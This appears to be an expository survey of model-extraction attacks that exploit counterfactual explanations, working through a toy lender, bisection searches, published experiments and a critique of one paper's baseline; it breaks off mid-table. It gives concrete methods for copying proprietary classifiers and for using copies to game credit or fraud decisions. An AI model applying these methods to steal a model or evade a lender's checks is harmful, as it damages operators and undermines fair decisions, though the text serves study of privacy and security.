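# Model extraction from counterfactual explanation queries

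## Counterfactual explanations, decision boundaries and copied models

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to someone's data that would have reversed an automated decision about them. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this kind of explanation and gave the example of a lender that refused a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 a year but would have offered one at £45,000. The applicant learns what to change, and the lender does not have to describe how its model works.

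Model extraction means sending inputs to a model, recording its answers and building a copy of the model from them. A counterfactual explanation gives the copier more information than an ordinary answer because, besides the decision on one input, it includes a second input, usually close to the first, that gets the opposite decision. The decision boundary, which separates approvals from refusals, lies somewhere between the two inputs, and a person with enough such pairs can start to map it.

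### Scores, thresholds and boundaries

A binary classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns one of two classes. Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. In *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2024), the score m(x) lies between 0 and 1, and the favourable decision requires a score of at least 0.5. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the score equals the threshold. It is a line or a curve when there are two features, a surface when there are three, and a hypersurface of d − 1 dimensions when there are d.

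Take a lender who looks at income and savings, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and approves when

$$3\cdot\text{income}+4\cdot\text{savings}\;\ge\;5.$$

An applicant at (0.6, 0.5) scores 1.8 + 2.0 = 3.8, so the lender refuses. The boundary is a straight line from (1, 0.5) to (0.333, 1) across one corner of the square of possible applicants, so the lender refuses anyone with savings below 0.5, whatever they earn.

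The rule would be the same if the lender reported a probability. Logistic regression, the standard method in credit scoring, puts the sum through a fixed S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−(sum − 5)), which turns the applicant's 3.8 into about 0.23 and the threshold of 5 into 0.5. Because the curve always rises, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, treat logistic regression as a linear rule. They also point out that banks often face restrictions on nonlinear models, so the example lender is more realistic than it looks.

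### The nearest input with the opposite decision

For a classifier f and an input x, the counterfactual c is the solution of

$$\min_{c}\; d(x,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(c)\neq f(x).$$

Everything then depends on the distance d. Three choices recur in the literature:

$$d_1=\sum_i|x_i-c_i|,\qquad d_2=\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-c_i)^2},\qquad d_\infty=\max_i|x_i-c_i|.$$

L1 adds up the changes to all features, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L-infinity counts only the largest single change. The refused applicant is 1.2 points short, and each distance leads to different advice.

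| Distance | Closest counterfactual to (0.6, 0.5) | Distance from the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0.600, 0.800) | 0.300 |
| L2 | (0.744, 0.692) | 0.240 |
| L-infinity | (0.771, 0.671) | 0.171 |

Under L2, the shortest path to a line is perpendicular to it, which for this lender is the direction (3, 4). Moving by t(3, 4) raises the sum by 25t, so closing the gap of 1.2 requires t = 0.048, and the applicant moves by (0.144, 0.192). Under L1, a unit of income adds as much distance as a unit of savings but raises the sum by 3 instead of 4, so the whole change goes into savings. Under L-infinity, only the larger of the two changes counts towards the distance, so both features rise by the same amount, 1.2/7.

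All three answers lie exactly on the boundary, as the closest answer for a refused applicant always does. If an answer lay inside the approved region, a point slightly nearer the applicant would also be approved, so the answer would not be the closest. For an approved applicant, there is strictly no closest refused point, because the lender approves at exactly 5 and the refused region therefore excludes the boundary. Otto and colleagues follow the usual practice and return the boundary point anyway.

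"Closest counterfactual" therefore means little unless the distance is specified. Dissanayake and Dutta use the phrase only for L2. Wachter and colleagues preferred L1, with each feature's change divided by how much that feature typically varies in the data, because L1 tends to leave most features unchanged and short advice is easier to follow. They tried both distances on a small neural network that predicts law students' grades. For a student with a prior grade average of 3.7 and an entrance-exam score of 48, they looked for changes that would lower the prediction to the average. The L2 counterfactual, adjusted for the spread of each feature, changed the grade average to 3.5 and the exam score to 33.1, while the L1 counterfactual changed only the exam score, to 32.4.

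For the toy lender the minimisation takes one line of algebra. For a neural network it is a hard search, and practical generators settle for an approximate result. One of the best known is DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. It returns k answers at once, on the reasoning that an applicant who cannot raise her income may still be able to do something else, and it looks for the set that minimises

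$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{loss}(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\,\text{diversity}(c_1,\dots,c_k).$$

The first term penalises answers that miss the desired decision y, the second penalises distance, and the third rewards answers that differ from one another. DiCE starts from random points and improves them by gradient descent, taking at most 5,000 small downhill steps. The objective has many local minima, so the search is not guaranteed to find the lowest one, or even to return answers that all flip the decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that all of DiCE's answers were valid on two sets of credit data, but that the average share of valid answers on hospital triage data ranged from 68 to 99 per cent.

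Valid answers from DiCE may also sit well past the boundary. The diversity term pushes them apart, and the loss falls to zero only once the score clears the threshold by a margin. If the toy lender used logistic regression, that would happen at a sum of 6, although 5 is enough for the loan. Exact generators exist for some models. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) used one called OCEAN, which finds the true optimum for decision trees and forests by integer programming. The paper also noted that DiCE's answers need not lie next to a boundary.

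### What counts as a copy

The model under attack is the target model and the copy is the surrogate. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, the first study of the attack, took over a distinction from Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, that the rest of the subject depends on. Accuracy is agreement with the truth: did the people whom the surrogate would approve in fact repay? Fidelity is agreement with the target model, mistakes included. For a surrogate f̂ and a reference set R of inputs,

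$$\text{Fid}(\hat f)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}\mathbf 1\big[\hat f(x)=f(x)\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two models decide alike and 0 if they differ. Suppose the lender's model misjudges 200 of 1,000 past borrowers. A surrogate that judged all 1,000 correctly would have an accuracy of 100 per cent and a fidelity of 80 per cent. As a credit model it would be superb, and as a copy rather poor.

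A fidelity figure should be reported with the set of inputs on which it was measured. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, measured agreement both on test data that resemble the training data and on points drawn uniformly from the whole input space. The two measures can differ widely. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for pictures of clothing. In the most favourable runs, which even reproduced the random choices made in the target's training, the copies agreed with the target on 93.7 per cent of test images but only 65.7 per cent of random inputs.

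A surrogate can also have high fidelity without having learned anything about the decision boundary. The toy lender's approved corner covers one sixth of the square, so a surrogate that refuses everybody has a fidelity of 83 per cent on uniform inputs.

Functional equivalence, the strictest standard that queries alone can meet, requires f̂(x) = f(x) for every possible x, which makes fidelity 100 per cent on any reference set. It does not require identical parameters. A lender who approves when 6·income + 8·savings reaches 10 makes the same decisions as the one above, and no query could distinguish them. Even this standard is hard to meet for neural networks. Jagielski and colleagues constructed small networks that can be copied exactly only with a number of queries exponential in the network's width. They also proved that checking two networks for equivalence is NP-hard (no efficient general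 method is known, and most computer scientists doubt there is one), even when both sets of weights are available. The term is sometimes used more loosely. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its goal as a functionally equivalent surrogate but measures agreement on held-out data, which is fidelity.

### Why anyone wants a copy

The most obvious reason to copy a model is to save money. When Tramèr and colleagues surveyed online prediction services in 2016, Google charged at least 50 cents per 1,000 queries for access to another customer's model, and a user with a working copy could stop paying. Some providers also recover the cost of training through later query fees, which they would lose from users with copies. Someone who copies a model to save money wants accurate predictions and would prefer not to reproduce the target's mistakes.

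Fidelity matters more to someone who plans to use the copy against the original. With a copy of the lender's model, a dishonest applicant can test thousands of invented profiles without the lender noticing, then submit the one that is easiest to fake. Tramèr and colleagues described this kind of evasion for spam and fraud filters, and Wachter and colleagues list gaming among the reasons operators keep their systems secret. An attacker can also use a copy to prepare a privacy attack such as membership inference, which tries to establish whether a given person's record was in the training data. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) adds that the original service's access controls and usage limits do not apply to work on a copy.

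Some people copy models without meaning harm. Dissanayake and Dutta mention applicants who pool their results to judge their chances before applying, since in some places applying for a credit card lowers the applicant's credit score. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who can query a confidential model but not inspect it, and who wants to know, for example, whether the home postcode affects loan decisions. If the model is linear and the counterfactuals are exact under L2, one query is enough, because the difference between the applicant and the counterfactual is proportional to the model's weights, so the postcode changes if and only if its weight is nonzero.

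That result depends entirely on the choice of distance. In the table above, the L1 counterfactual leaves income unchanged even though income has a weight of 3, so an auditor who applied the same test would wrongly conclude that income doesn't affect the decision. Wachter and colleagues had warned more generally that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but that we can't infer race had no effect from a counterfactual that leaves it unchanged.

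### What the copier can ask and what the copier knows

Nearly every paper on the subject calls its attack "black-box", meaning that the attacker cannot see the model's parameters. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, complain that the label covers attackers with very unequal powers, from those who receive only the model's decisions to those who also receive a counterfactual with each decision. Results are comparable only between attackers with similar means, and a few differences between attackers matter most.

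An attacker who can enter any income and savings into an online form can choose the queries that reveal most about the model, while one who collects refusal letters from real applicants can't choose the inputs. Otto and colleagues analyse both situations for linear models, and the attacker who can choose the queries is much stronger.

Some services give counterfactuals to both approved and refused applicants (two-sided), while others give them only to refused applicants (one-sided). Dissanayake and Dutta consider the one-sided case more common, since people approved for a loan seldom ask what would get them refused. One-sided counterfactuals also make the model harder to copy, because a surrogate trained naively on refusals far from the decision boundary and counterfactuals close to it tends to put its own boundary in the wrong place, an error known as boundary shift.

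The exactness of the counterfactuals matters at least as much. A proof that treats each counterfactual as a boundary point applies to the toy lender's counterfactual, (0.744, 0.692), but not to a DiCE counterfactual that overshoots the boundary. Khouna and colleagues make an even stronger assumption, that the service will find the closest counterfactual inside any region the attacker names. Magara and colleagues object that deployed services rarely offer this.

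An attacker with background knowledge of how incomes and savings are distributed among real applicants can choose queries that resemble those applicants, and fidelity is usually measured on similar inputs. Aïvodji and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the training distribution, those who know only the distribution of each feature separately, and those who know neither. They also vary what the attacker knows about the target's architecture.

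The attacker has a query budget, which a service may enforce through fees or limits. The attacker can receive more counterfactuals than the number of queries it makes. If a generator returns five diverse counterfactuals per query, 100 queries yield up to 500 counterfactuals.

To measure what explanations contribute, Oksuz and colleagues propose comparing each attack with and without them, keeping the attacker's budget and background knowledge the same. Many studies also change the query strategy, which makes it unclear what caused the gain. Magara and colleagues ran the more controlled comparison for LIME, an explanation method that reports which features mattered and the range of values into which each one falls. The edges of those ranges raised the fidelity of an existing attack by as much as 41 percentage points. However, the edges were simple statistics of the background data, so an attacker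 with a sample of similar data could compute them without the explanations and gain about as much.

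## Before 2020: finding a boundary from yes-or-no answers, and the belief that counterfactuals reveal little

Lowd and Meek (2005) worked out in *Adversarial Learning* how to recover a linear decision boundary from label queries, which return only a decision. This was twelve years before Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations. Lowd and Meek had in mind spammers, who can send test messages to their own account behind the filter, see which ones arrive, and look for the smallest change that gets an advertisement through. Spammers don't need a full copy of the filter for that, but Lowd and Meek's method produces one when the features are continuous.

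### Searching with decisions alone

The attacker starts with one refused input and one accepted input. In the earlier example, where the lender approves when 3·income + 4·savings reaches 5, the attacker might know that the lender refuses (0.6, 0.5) and accepts (0.8, 0.9), but not the weights or the threshold.

The attacker first turns the refused applicant into the accepted one, one feature at a time, and asks for a decision after each change. Raising income to 0.8 brings the sum to 4.4, and the lender still refuses. Raising savings to 0.9 as well brings it to 6.0, and the lender approves. The decision flipped when savings changed, so savings carries some weight. With n features, this step takes at most n queries.

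The attacker then uses bisection, holding income at 0.8 and trying savings halfway between the refused value, 0.5, and the accepted one, 0.9. The lender approves at 0.7, refuses at 0.6 and approves at 0.65. Each answer halves the interval that contains the boundary, and the search converges on the boundary point (0.8, 0.65).

From that point the attacker raises savings by 0.1, to 0.75, and then searches for the income at which the lender starts to refuse. It is 0.667. A cut of 0.133 in income therefore cancels a rise of 0.1 in savings, which makes the weight of income three quarters of the weight of savings. If savings has weight 1, income has weight 0.75, and the boundary point gives the threshold: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.65 = 1.25. These are the lender's own numbers divided by 4, so they produce the same decisions. A model with more features requires one more search for each. (Lowd and Meek step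 by 1 instead of 0.1, which would leave the toy lender's scale. Where a feature has no upper limit, they double the change until the decision flips and then bisect.)

Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can find every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε in a polynomial number of queries. The count for each feature grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε and of the ratio between the weights, so the total for n features is of the order

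$$n\,\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)+\text{size}(c)\big),$$

where size(c) is the length of the classifier when someone writes its numbers out in digits. Otto and colleagues list the bound without the factor n, which makes it a count per feature. Because of the logarithm, accuracy is cheap: halving the permitted error costs about one extra query per feature.

Bisection needs intermediate values, though, and a yes-or-no feature has none. For linear classifiers with only such features, Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given feature can ever change the decision is NP-complete. They settled for finding a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. They tested this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, and in more than half of the successful runs the result was within 17 per cent of the minimum. The median number of queries ranged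 from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer could use. Loan applications contain many yes-or-no questions, so the result for continuous features probably somewhat overstates how easy the attack would be there.

### What scores and leaf identifiers add

The commercial prediction services that Tramèr and colleagues attacked in 2016 returned more than a decision. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all sent a confidence score with it, and for logistic regression the score makes searching unnecessary. If s is the score, w the weights and β the constant, then

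$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=w\cdot x+\beta,$$

which is a linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model with d features has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 suitable queries determine it.

For the toy lender, three queries are enough. If the lender reports logistic scores, it returns about 0.0067, 0.119 and 0.269 for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The left-hand side of the equation is then −5, −2 and −1, so the constant is −5, income adds 3 and savings adds 4.

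Tramèr and colleagues copied a range of logistic models this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the targets on every input they tested. At Google's minimum price, the attack would have cost less than ten cents. The attacker can send all the queries in a single batch, since none depends on an earlier answer. The parameters of a neural network can't be solved for directly, so Tramèr and colleagues fitted a copy to the scores by gradient descent. For a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 11,125 queries gave 99.96 per cent agreement on test data and 99.99 per cent on random inputs.

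A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features instead of computing a smooth score, and each path through the tests ends at a leaf, which holds a decision. BigML's trees also attached a confidence value to each leaf. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the decision and confidence together often identified the leaf, and they called the attack that uses this "path finding".

The paper's example is a decision tree that splits on an object's size, from 0 to 100, and its colour. The attacker queries a red object of size 50 and receives the identifier of leaf 2. Sizes 0 and 100 lead to other leaves, so the tree must split on size both below and above 50, and bisection finds these splits at 40 and 60. The attacker then tries each colour and finds that only red leads to leaf 2. The attacker now knows the full condition for that leaf (red, and larger than 40 but no larger than 60) and has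 several inputs that reach other leaves. The attacker repeats the procedure from those inputs until no unexplored leaf remains.

On BigML, the attack recovered every path of a 26-leaf tree for German credit data in 1,722 queries. A second version needed 1,150 because it used inputs with missing features, which BigML also accepted. An empty input stops at the root, so the attacker fills in one feature at a time to find which one the root splits on, then works down the tree. Both versions depend on telling leaves apart. In a tree built from a survey about steak, 193 leaves shared 28 identifiers, and the tree extracted by the first version matched the target on only 86 per cent of random inputs.

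An obvious defence is to round the scores or withhold them. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack on multiclass logistic models, and even rounding to two left the attacker far better off than with decisions alone. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the scores from the two-class logistic models, Lowd and Meek's search still worked, but it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. A less exact copy, with more than 99 per cent agreement, took 827 queries. They made it by repeatedly retraining a surrogate and querying the inputs where its predictions were least certain. They did not try to copy trees from decisions alone.

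### One counterfactual in label queries

A recourse API that hides its scores but returns counterfactuals falls between these two situations, and bisection can help measure where. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, k label queries narrow the position of the boundary to an interval of width 2⁻ᵏ. Locating one boundary point to within 0.001 therefore takes about 10 label queries, since 2⁻¹⁰ is 1/1,024.

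Now suppose the lender uses 23 features. A linear rule has 23 weights and a threshold, but only their ratios matter, which leaves 23 numbers to find. Each boundary point supplies one equation, so the attacker needs 23 points whose equations are independent. At 10 queries per search, finding them takes about 230 queries.

One exact L2 counterfactual can replace all of them, because the change from the original input is proportional to the weights. For the toy applicant, that change is (0.144, 0.192), so the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4. Substituting the counterfactual, (0.744, 0.692), into 3·income + 4·savings gives the threshold, 5. The same arithmetic works with 23 features. Otto and colleagues later proved that a single counterfactual suffices for linear models under L2 and similar distances.

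Other counterfactuals are worth much less.

| Answer from a linear model with 23 features | What the attacker obtains | Approximate value in label queries, at precision 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact L2 counterfactual | The whole boundary | 230 |
| Exact L1 counterfactual that changes one feature | One boundary point, and a feature that no other outweighs | 10 or a little more |
| Counterfactual that changes one feature by 0.25 and overshoots | An interval of width 0.25 that contains the boundary | 2 |

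The last row follows from the halving rule, because an ordinary search would reach an interval of width 0.25 after two queries. An overshooting answer also gives the attacker the accepted input that Lowd and Meek's method requires at the start.

The figure of 230 is probably low. Tramèr and colleagues measured an average of 2,050 queries, or about 50 per unknown parameter. Their figure is higher partly because a real search must first find an interval to bisect, and probably also because they wanted closer agreement. The number of label queries that one counterfactual replaces also depends on the precision. At one part in a million, each boundary point takes 20 label queries, so the linear model takes 460, while the exact counterfactual still takes one query. If the boundary is curved, an exact L2 counterfactual gives its position and slope at one place, which would again take a couple of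 hundred label queries with 23 features, but the attacker needs to query again for every other stretch of the boundary.

### The case that counterfactuals spare trade secrets

Wachter and colleagues saw counterfactuals as a way to explain a decision without opening the "black box". They were answering two objections to a legal right to explanation. One was that nobody can explain a network with millions of internal values to a layperson. The other was that an explanation detailed enough to be meaningful would expose trade secrets or other people's data. A counterfactual helps with both because it doesn't disclose the calculation.

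The proposal also suited European law as Wachter and colleagues read it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a person's right of access to be balanced against the company's trade secrets. Under the earlier Data Protection Directive, courts and regulators had generally not made companies reveal source code, weights or even the full list of variables. A counterfactual discloses far less than any of these. It concerns one person and, in the sparse form that Wachter and colleagues preferred, only a few features. One of their examples, from a diabetes model with eight inputs, tells the patient only which insulin level would have produced a risk score of 0.51.

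The toy lender shows how much such an answer can hide. Under L1, the applicant at (0.6, 0.5) learns that savings of 0.8 would have been enough. A lender who ignored income altogether and approved everybody with savings of at least 0.8 would have sent the same letter. So would any lender with a boundary through (0.6, 0.8) and a positive weight on income smaller than the weight on savings. The applicant has useful advice and can't tell which of these lenders wrote it. For a single sparse answer, then, the argument is a good one. (It fails at the first answer if the model is linear and the lender returns exact L2 counterfactuals.)

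They wrote that counterfactuals are less likely to reveal trade secrets provided that "reasonable limitations are set on the number of counterfactuals" a company must provide. They did not suggest a number, and their other recommendations would all increase it. They wanted companies to explain favourable decisions as well as unfavourable ones, to offer a diverse set of counterfactuals for each, and perhaps to run "auditing APIs" through which individuals or outside auditors could request them automatically. Such an API would provide close to the access that someone trying to extract the model would want.

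### Many answers about one model

Doubts appeared within two years. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Machine Learning Predictions*, described a system that explained credit decisions through a text chat or a voice assistant. The models were decision trees, and the system could list every counterfactual for an applicant. Sokol and Flach pointed out that a tree's counterfactuals contain the exact values at which it splits. One answer from their model of FICO credit data gave the applicant four conditions to meet: fewer than three instalment accounts with a balance, fewer than three revolving accounts with a balance, no seriously overdue accounts on the public record, and at most two loans in the past twelve months. Path finding would have had to search for each of these thresholds.

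Sokol and Flach also observed that the counterfactuals of a nearest-neighbour model, which decides by comparing an applicant with stored records, can be training records. Such a counterfactual discloses another person's data, which Wachter and colleagues had expected counterfactuals in general not to do.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argued that short advice often serves applicants badly. A loan applicant whose letter says to earn more may move to a better-paid job and still be denied, because the model also counts length of employment, which the letter didn't mention. Lenders could instead offer several alternatives, or an interactive tool in which applicants try out changes. But Barocas and colleagues warned that either remedy could reveal enough of the model for someone to reconstruct it, and they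 expected companies that worry about intellectual property and gaming to refuse.

Neither paper tested an attack. Barocas and colleagues cited Tramèr and colleagues, who had worked with scores and decisions. Sokol and Flach left for future work the question of how few counterfactuals are needed to reverse-engineer a model. The closest experimental evidence was about another kind of explanation. Milli and colleagues had shown by 2019 that gradients, which measure how the score responds to small changes in each feature, can be enough to reconstruct a model.

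Still, a simple example shows the weak point in the 2017 argument. Suppose a second applicant, at (0.9, 0.3), also asks the toy lender for an L1 counterfactual. The lender replies that savings of 0.575 would have been enough, again recommending a change in savings but not in income. An attacker who has both letters, and knows what each applicant put on the form, has two boundary points, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.575). Along the straight line through them, savings fall by 0.225 as income rises by 0.3. The attacker therefore learns that the weights on income and savings are in the ratio 3 to 4, even though the lender recommended no change in income to either applicant.

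Wachter and colleagues had measured disclosure to one data subject, who sees one answer and learns little. Answers can be combined because they all describe the same boundary, and with 23 features, 23 suitable letters would be enough to find it, as these two were. Limiting the number of counterfactuals per person doesn't prevent this if applicants pool their letters, or if one person can submit 23 invented applications.

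Retraining gives the lender some protection. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain credit models, so letters collected over a year may describe several different boundaries, and an attacker who combines them will get an inaccurate copy. But the auditing APIs would remove much of that protection, because Wachter and colleagues wanted them to give access to the model used for each past decision.

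## 2020: Training a copy on queries and their counterfactuals

Aïvodji and colleagues ran the missing experiment in 2020. They treated each counterfactual as another labelled example and trained a neural network on all the examples together, rather than trying to calculate where the boundary lay, as an attacker with two exact letters could.

### Pooling queries and counterfactuals

The attacker starts with a list of inputs, real or invented. For each input x, the attacker requests the target model's decision f(x) and a counterfactual c, then stores x with the decision it received and c with the opposite one. After n inputs the pool is

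$$T=\{(x_i,\,f(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{n}\;\cup\;\{(c_i,\,1-f(x_i))\}_{i=1}^{n},$$

where 0 and 1 stand for the two decisions. The attacker trains a surrogate on this pool in the ordinary way. From the toy lender, the applicant at (0.6, 0.5) would contribute that point as a refusal and (0.744, 0.692) as an approval.

Each pair contains one refusal and one approval, so the pool always holds n of each. The toy lender approves one sixth of uniformly drawn applicants, so 1,000 label queries would return about 167 approvals and 833 refusals, while 1,000 queries with counterfactuals give 1,000 of each. The classes balance only if the service explains both favourable and unfavourable decisions and returns one valid counterfactual per query. With five counterfactuals per query and a target that refuses 81 per cent of inputs, approvals would make up 71 per cent of the pool.

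The attacker can also send every query in a single batch, because the service does the searching for counterfactuals. Bisection, by contrast, needs each answer to choose the next query. Aïvodji and colleagues expected such batches to be hard to detect through query monitoring, since a few hundred unrelated queries look much like ordinary use. They also noted that watermarks don't help against someone who keeps the copy private.

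### Three datasets and five scenarios

Aïvodji and colleagues used three public datasets. Adult Income has 48,842 records from the 1994 US census, with 11 features, and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 7,214 offenders in Florida, with 8 features, and is used to predict whether they re-offend within two years. Default Credit covers 29,986 credit-card clients in Taiwan. Its 23 features include the credit limit, age and six months of repayment history, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016).

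They trained the targets on 67 per cent of each dataset, kept 16.5 per cent for testing and gave the attacker the remaining 16.5 per cent as a pool of realistic inputs. The targets were small neural networks, with hidden layers of 75 and 50 neurons for Adult and COMPAS and one layer of 50 for Default Credit, though a table in the paper lists an extra layer of 100 neurons for each. Their test accuracy was 84.7 per cent on Adult, 66.3 per cent on COMPAS and 80.7 per cent on Default Credit.

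DiCE generated the counterfactuals, some of which are strange as advice. For example, the Adult model put a 33-year-old woman in the lower income class, and DiCE returned two counterfactuals for her. One had a doctorate, a capital gain of $33,703 and one hour less work a week. The other had a white-collar job, a capital gain of $99,985 and a capital loss of $4,333. An applicant could do little with either, but they give someone copying the model two more labelled points.

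In three of the scenarios, DiCE returned one counterfactual per query, and the attacker's knowledge of the data varied. The attacker drew inputs from the realistic pool, built them by sampling each feature separately from its marginal distribution, or drew them uniformly from the whole input space. In the other two scenarios, the attacker had the realistic pool. DiCE returned three, five or seven counterfactuals per query in one of these. In the other, it returned five, and Aïvodji and colleagues varied the weights on closeness and diversity.

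The budgets were 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 queries. Each published figure for the single-counterfactual attacks is an average over 10 runs. Aïvodji and colleagues also varied whether the attacker knew the target's architecture and whether DiCE could use the training data to generate counterfactuals.

### Fidelity with up to 1,000 queries

These are the fidelities on test data, in per cent, when the attacker knew the architecture and DiCE used the training data.

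| Data and source of the inputs | 100 queries | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, realistic pool | 89.0 | 92.1 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| COMPAS, realistic pool | 87.1 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 92.9 |
| Default Credit, realistic pool | 97.1 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 98.6 |
| Adult, feature marginals only | 86.2 | 89.1 | 91.7 | 93.0 |
| Adult, uniformly random | 82.3 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 85.1 |

With 1,000 queries from the realistic pool, the copies were also about as accurate as the target models. On Adult, their accuracy was about 84 per cent, within a percentage point of the target's, and on COMPAS it was slightly higher than the target's.

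An attacker who knew only the marginals did about a percentage point worse at 1,000 queries. Attackers can often get marginals from published statistics, so this row is probably the most worrying for an operator. An attacker using uniform inputs did about nine points worse. Such inputs describe very unusual people. Most real people have no capital gains, but drawing uniformly from a range that reaches nearly $100,000 makes the typical gain about $50,000. Counterfactuals for these people show where the boundary lies in parts of the input space that contain hardly any test records.

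The last row may also contain a mistake. In two of the paper's four variants of the uniform scenario, fidelity and accuracy are both the same at 1,000 queries as at 500, to two decimal places. Averages over ten random draws seldom match that closely, so it's hard to say whether the extra 500 queries helped.

Knowing the architecture made almost no difference. An attacker without that knowledge tried five other architectures and kept the copy with the highest fidelity, which was within half a point of the informed attacker's on all three datasets. The uninformed attacker sometimes did better, possibly because it kept the best of five attempts while the informed attacker made only one. Whether DiCE used the training data also made little difference.

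On the Adult dataset, using more counterfactuals per query raised the copy's fidelity, and heavier weights on closeness and diversity generally did too. The diverse alternatives that Wachter and colleagues wanted applicants to receive therefore also help someone trying to copy the model.

Dissanayake and Dutta later repeated the attack in harder conditions, with 400 queries and counterfactuals only for refusals. They got 91 per cent on Adult and 92 per cent on COMPAS, close to the original figures, but only 89 per cent on Default Credit, where results varied widely between target models. Wang, Qian and Miao observed in *DualCF* (2022) that the pooling method is also prone to boundary shift.

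### The label-only baseline

To find out what the counterfactuals contributed, Aïvodji and colleagues also trained baseline surrogates on the target's decisions alone, using every record in the realistic pool. On Adult, the baseline had 8,059 labels and reached 81.28 per cent fidelity and 76.06 per cent accuracy. On Default Credit, it had 4,948 labels and reached 88.52 per cent fidelity and 77.86 per cent accuracy. The counterfactual attack did better on both datasets with 100 queries. Aïvodji and colleagues pointed out that even with uniformly random inputs, it beat a conventional attack that had eight times as many labels and full knowledge of the data distribution.

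The baseline's accuracies look suspicious because a model that predicted "low income" or "no default" for everybody would score almost exactly the same. According to the codebook that UCI distributes with Adult, 76.07 per cent of people earn $50,000 or less. In OpenML's *dataset_default_of_credit_card_clients* (2024), a copy of the credit-card data, 23,364 of 30,000 clients, or 77.88 per cent, did not default. The test sets contained about 8,059 and 4,948 people, so the discrepancy between the baseline's accuracy and these shares amounts to roughly one person in each set.

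The fidelities fit the same explanation. A surrogate that always predicts low income agrees with the target whenever the target predicts low income. If the Adult baseline did this, its fidelity of 81.28 per cent means that the target predicted high income for the other 18.72 per cent of the test set. About 23.94 per cent really had high incomes, and the target was wrong about 15.30 per cent of people. These figures imply that the target missed high earners who made up 10.26 per cent of the test set and wrongly labelled another 5.04 per cent as high earners. It therefore found 57 per cent of the high earners, and 73 per cent of its high-income predictions were right, which is plausible for a model of this accuracy. The same calculation for Default Credit gives a target that caught 32 per cent of defaulters and was right about 62 per cent of the clients it flagged. If the explanation were wrong,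 the calculation could have given an impossible result, such as a negative number of errors.

On Adult and Default Credit, the baseline's scores are identical to two decimal places whether or not the attacker knew the architecture. Different networks trained on the same labels normally disagree about at least a few records, so the match also suggests that the baseline networks gave every record the same label. On COMPAS, by contrast, the baseline reached 71.42 per cent fidelity with the target's own architecture and 85.04 per cent with the best of the others.

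The baseline must have given nearly every record the same answer, though this doesn't prove that it did so for all of them. The cause was probably imbalanced labels combined with a training penalty that pushes a network's weights towards zero. (The Adult target trained under the same penalty without collapsing, but it had four times as many records.) An attacker would have noticed a copy that put everyone in the same class, and could have retrained it with equal weight on both classes. If the pool resembled the test set, the target had put about 1,500 of the pool's 8,059 people in the high-income class, which is plenty to learn from.

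So the comparison overstates the advantage of counterfactuals, perhaps greatly. It shows that the attack beats a copy that learned nothing and always made the same prediction. More labels wouldn't have helped that copy, so the eightfold difference in labels is irrelevant. This problem does not affect the fidelities reported for the counterfactual attack. The fairest published comparison is on COMPAS, where the better baseline reached 85 per cent with 1,192 labels and the counterfactual attack reached 92 to 93 per cent with 1,000 queries and their counterfactuals. Oksuz and colleagues nevertheless repeat the "eight times" comparison in their 2026 review.

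### Fidelity against a constant prediction

The Adult baseline seems to have had the same problem as the invented lender's copy, which reached 83 per cent fidelity by refusing everybody. *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that on unbalanced data a model can appear good enough while performing poorly on the smaller class. For a lender, that class may be the people it approves or the defaulters it most wants to catch.

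A simple correction is to ask how much of the constant prediction's error a copy removes. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines such a measure for models that report probabilities, using squared differences between the two models. With yes-or-no decisions, each squared difference is 0 or 1, and the formula becomes

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{1-\text{Fid}(\text{copy})}{1-\text{Fid}(\text{constant})}.$$

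Skill is 1 for a perfect copy, 0 for the constant prediction, and negative for a copy that does worse than the constant prediction. The baseline's fidelity can serve as the constant prediction's fidelity for Adult and Default Credit.

| Copy | Fidelity (%) | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, 8,059 labels | 81.3 | 0 |
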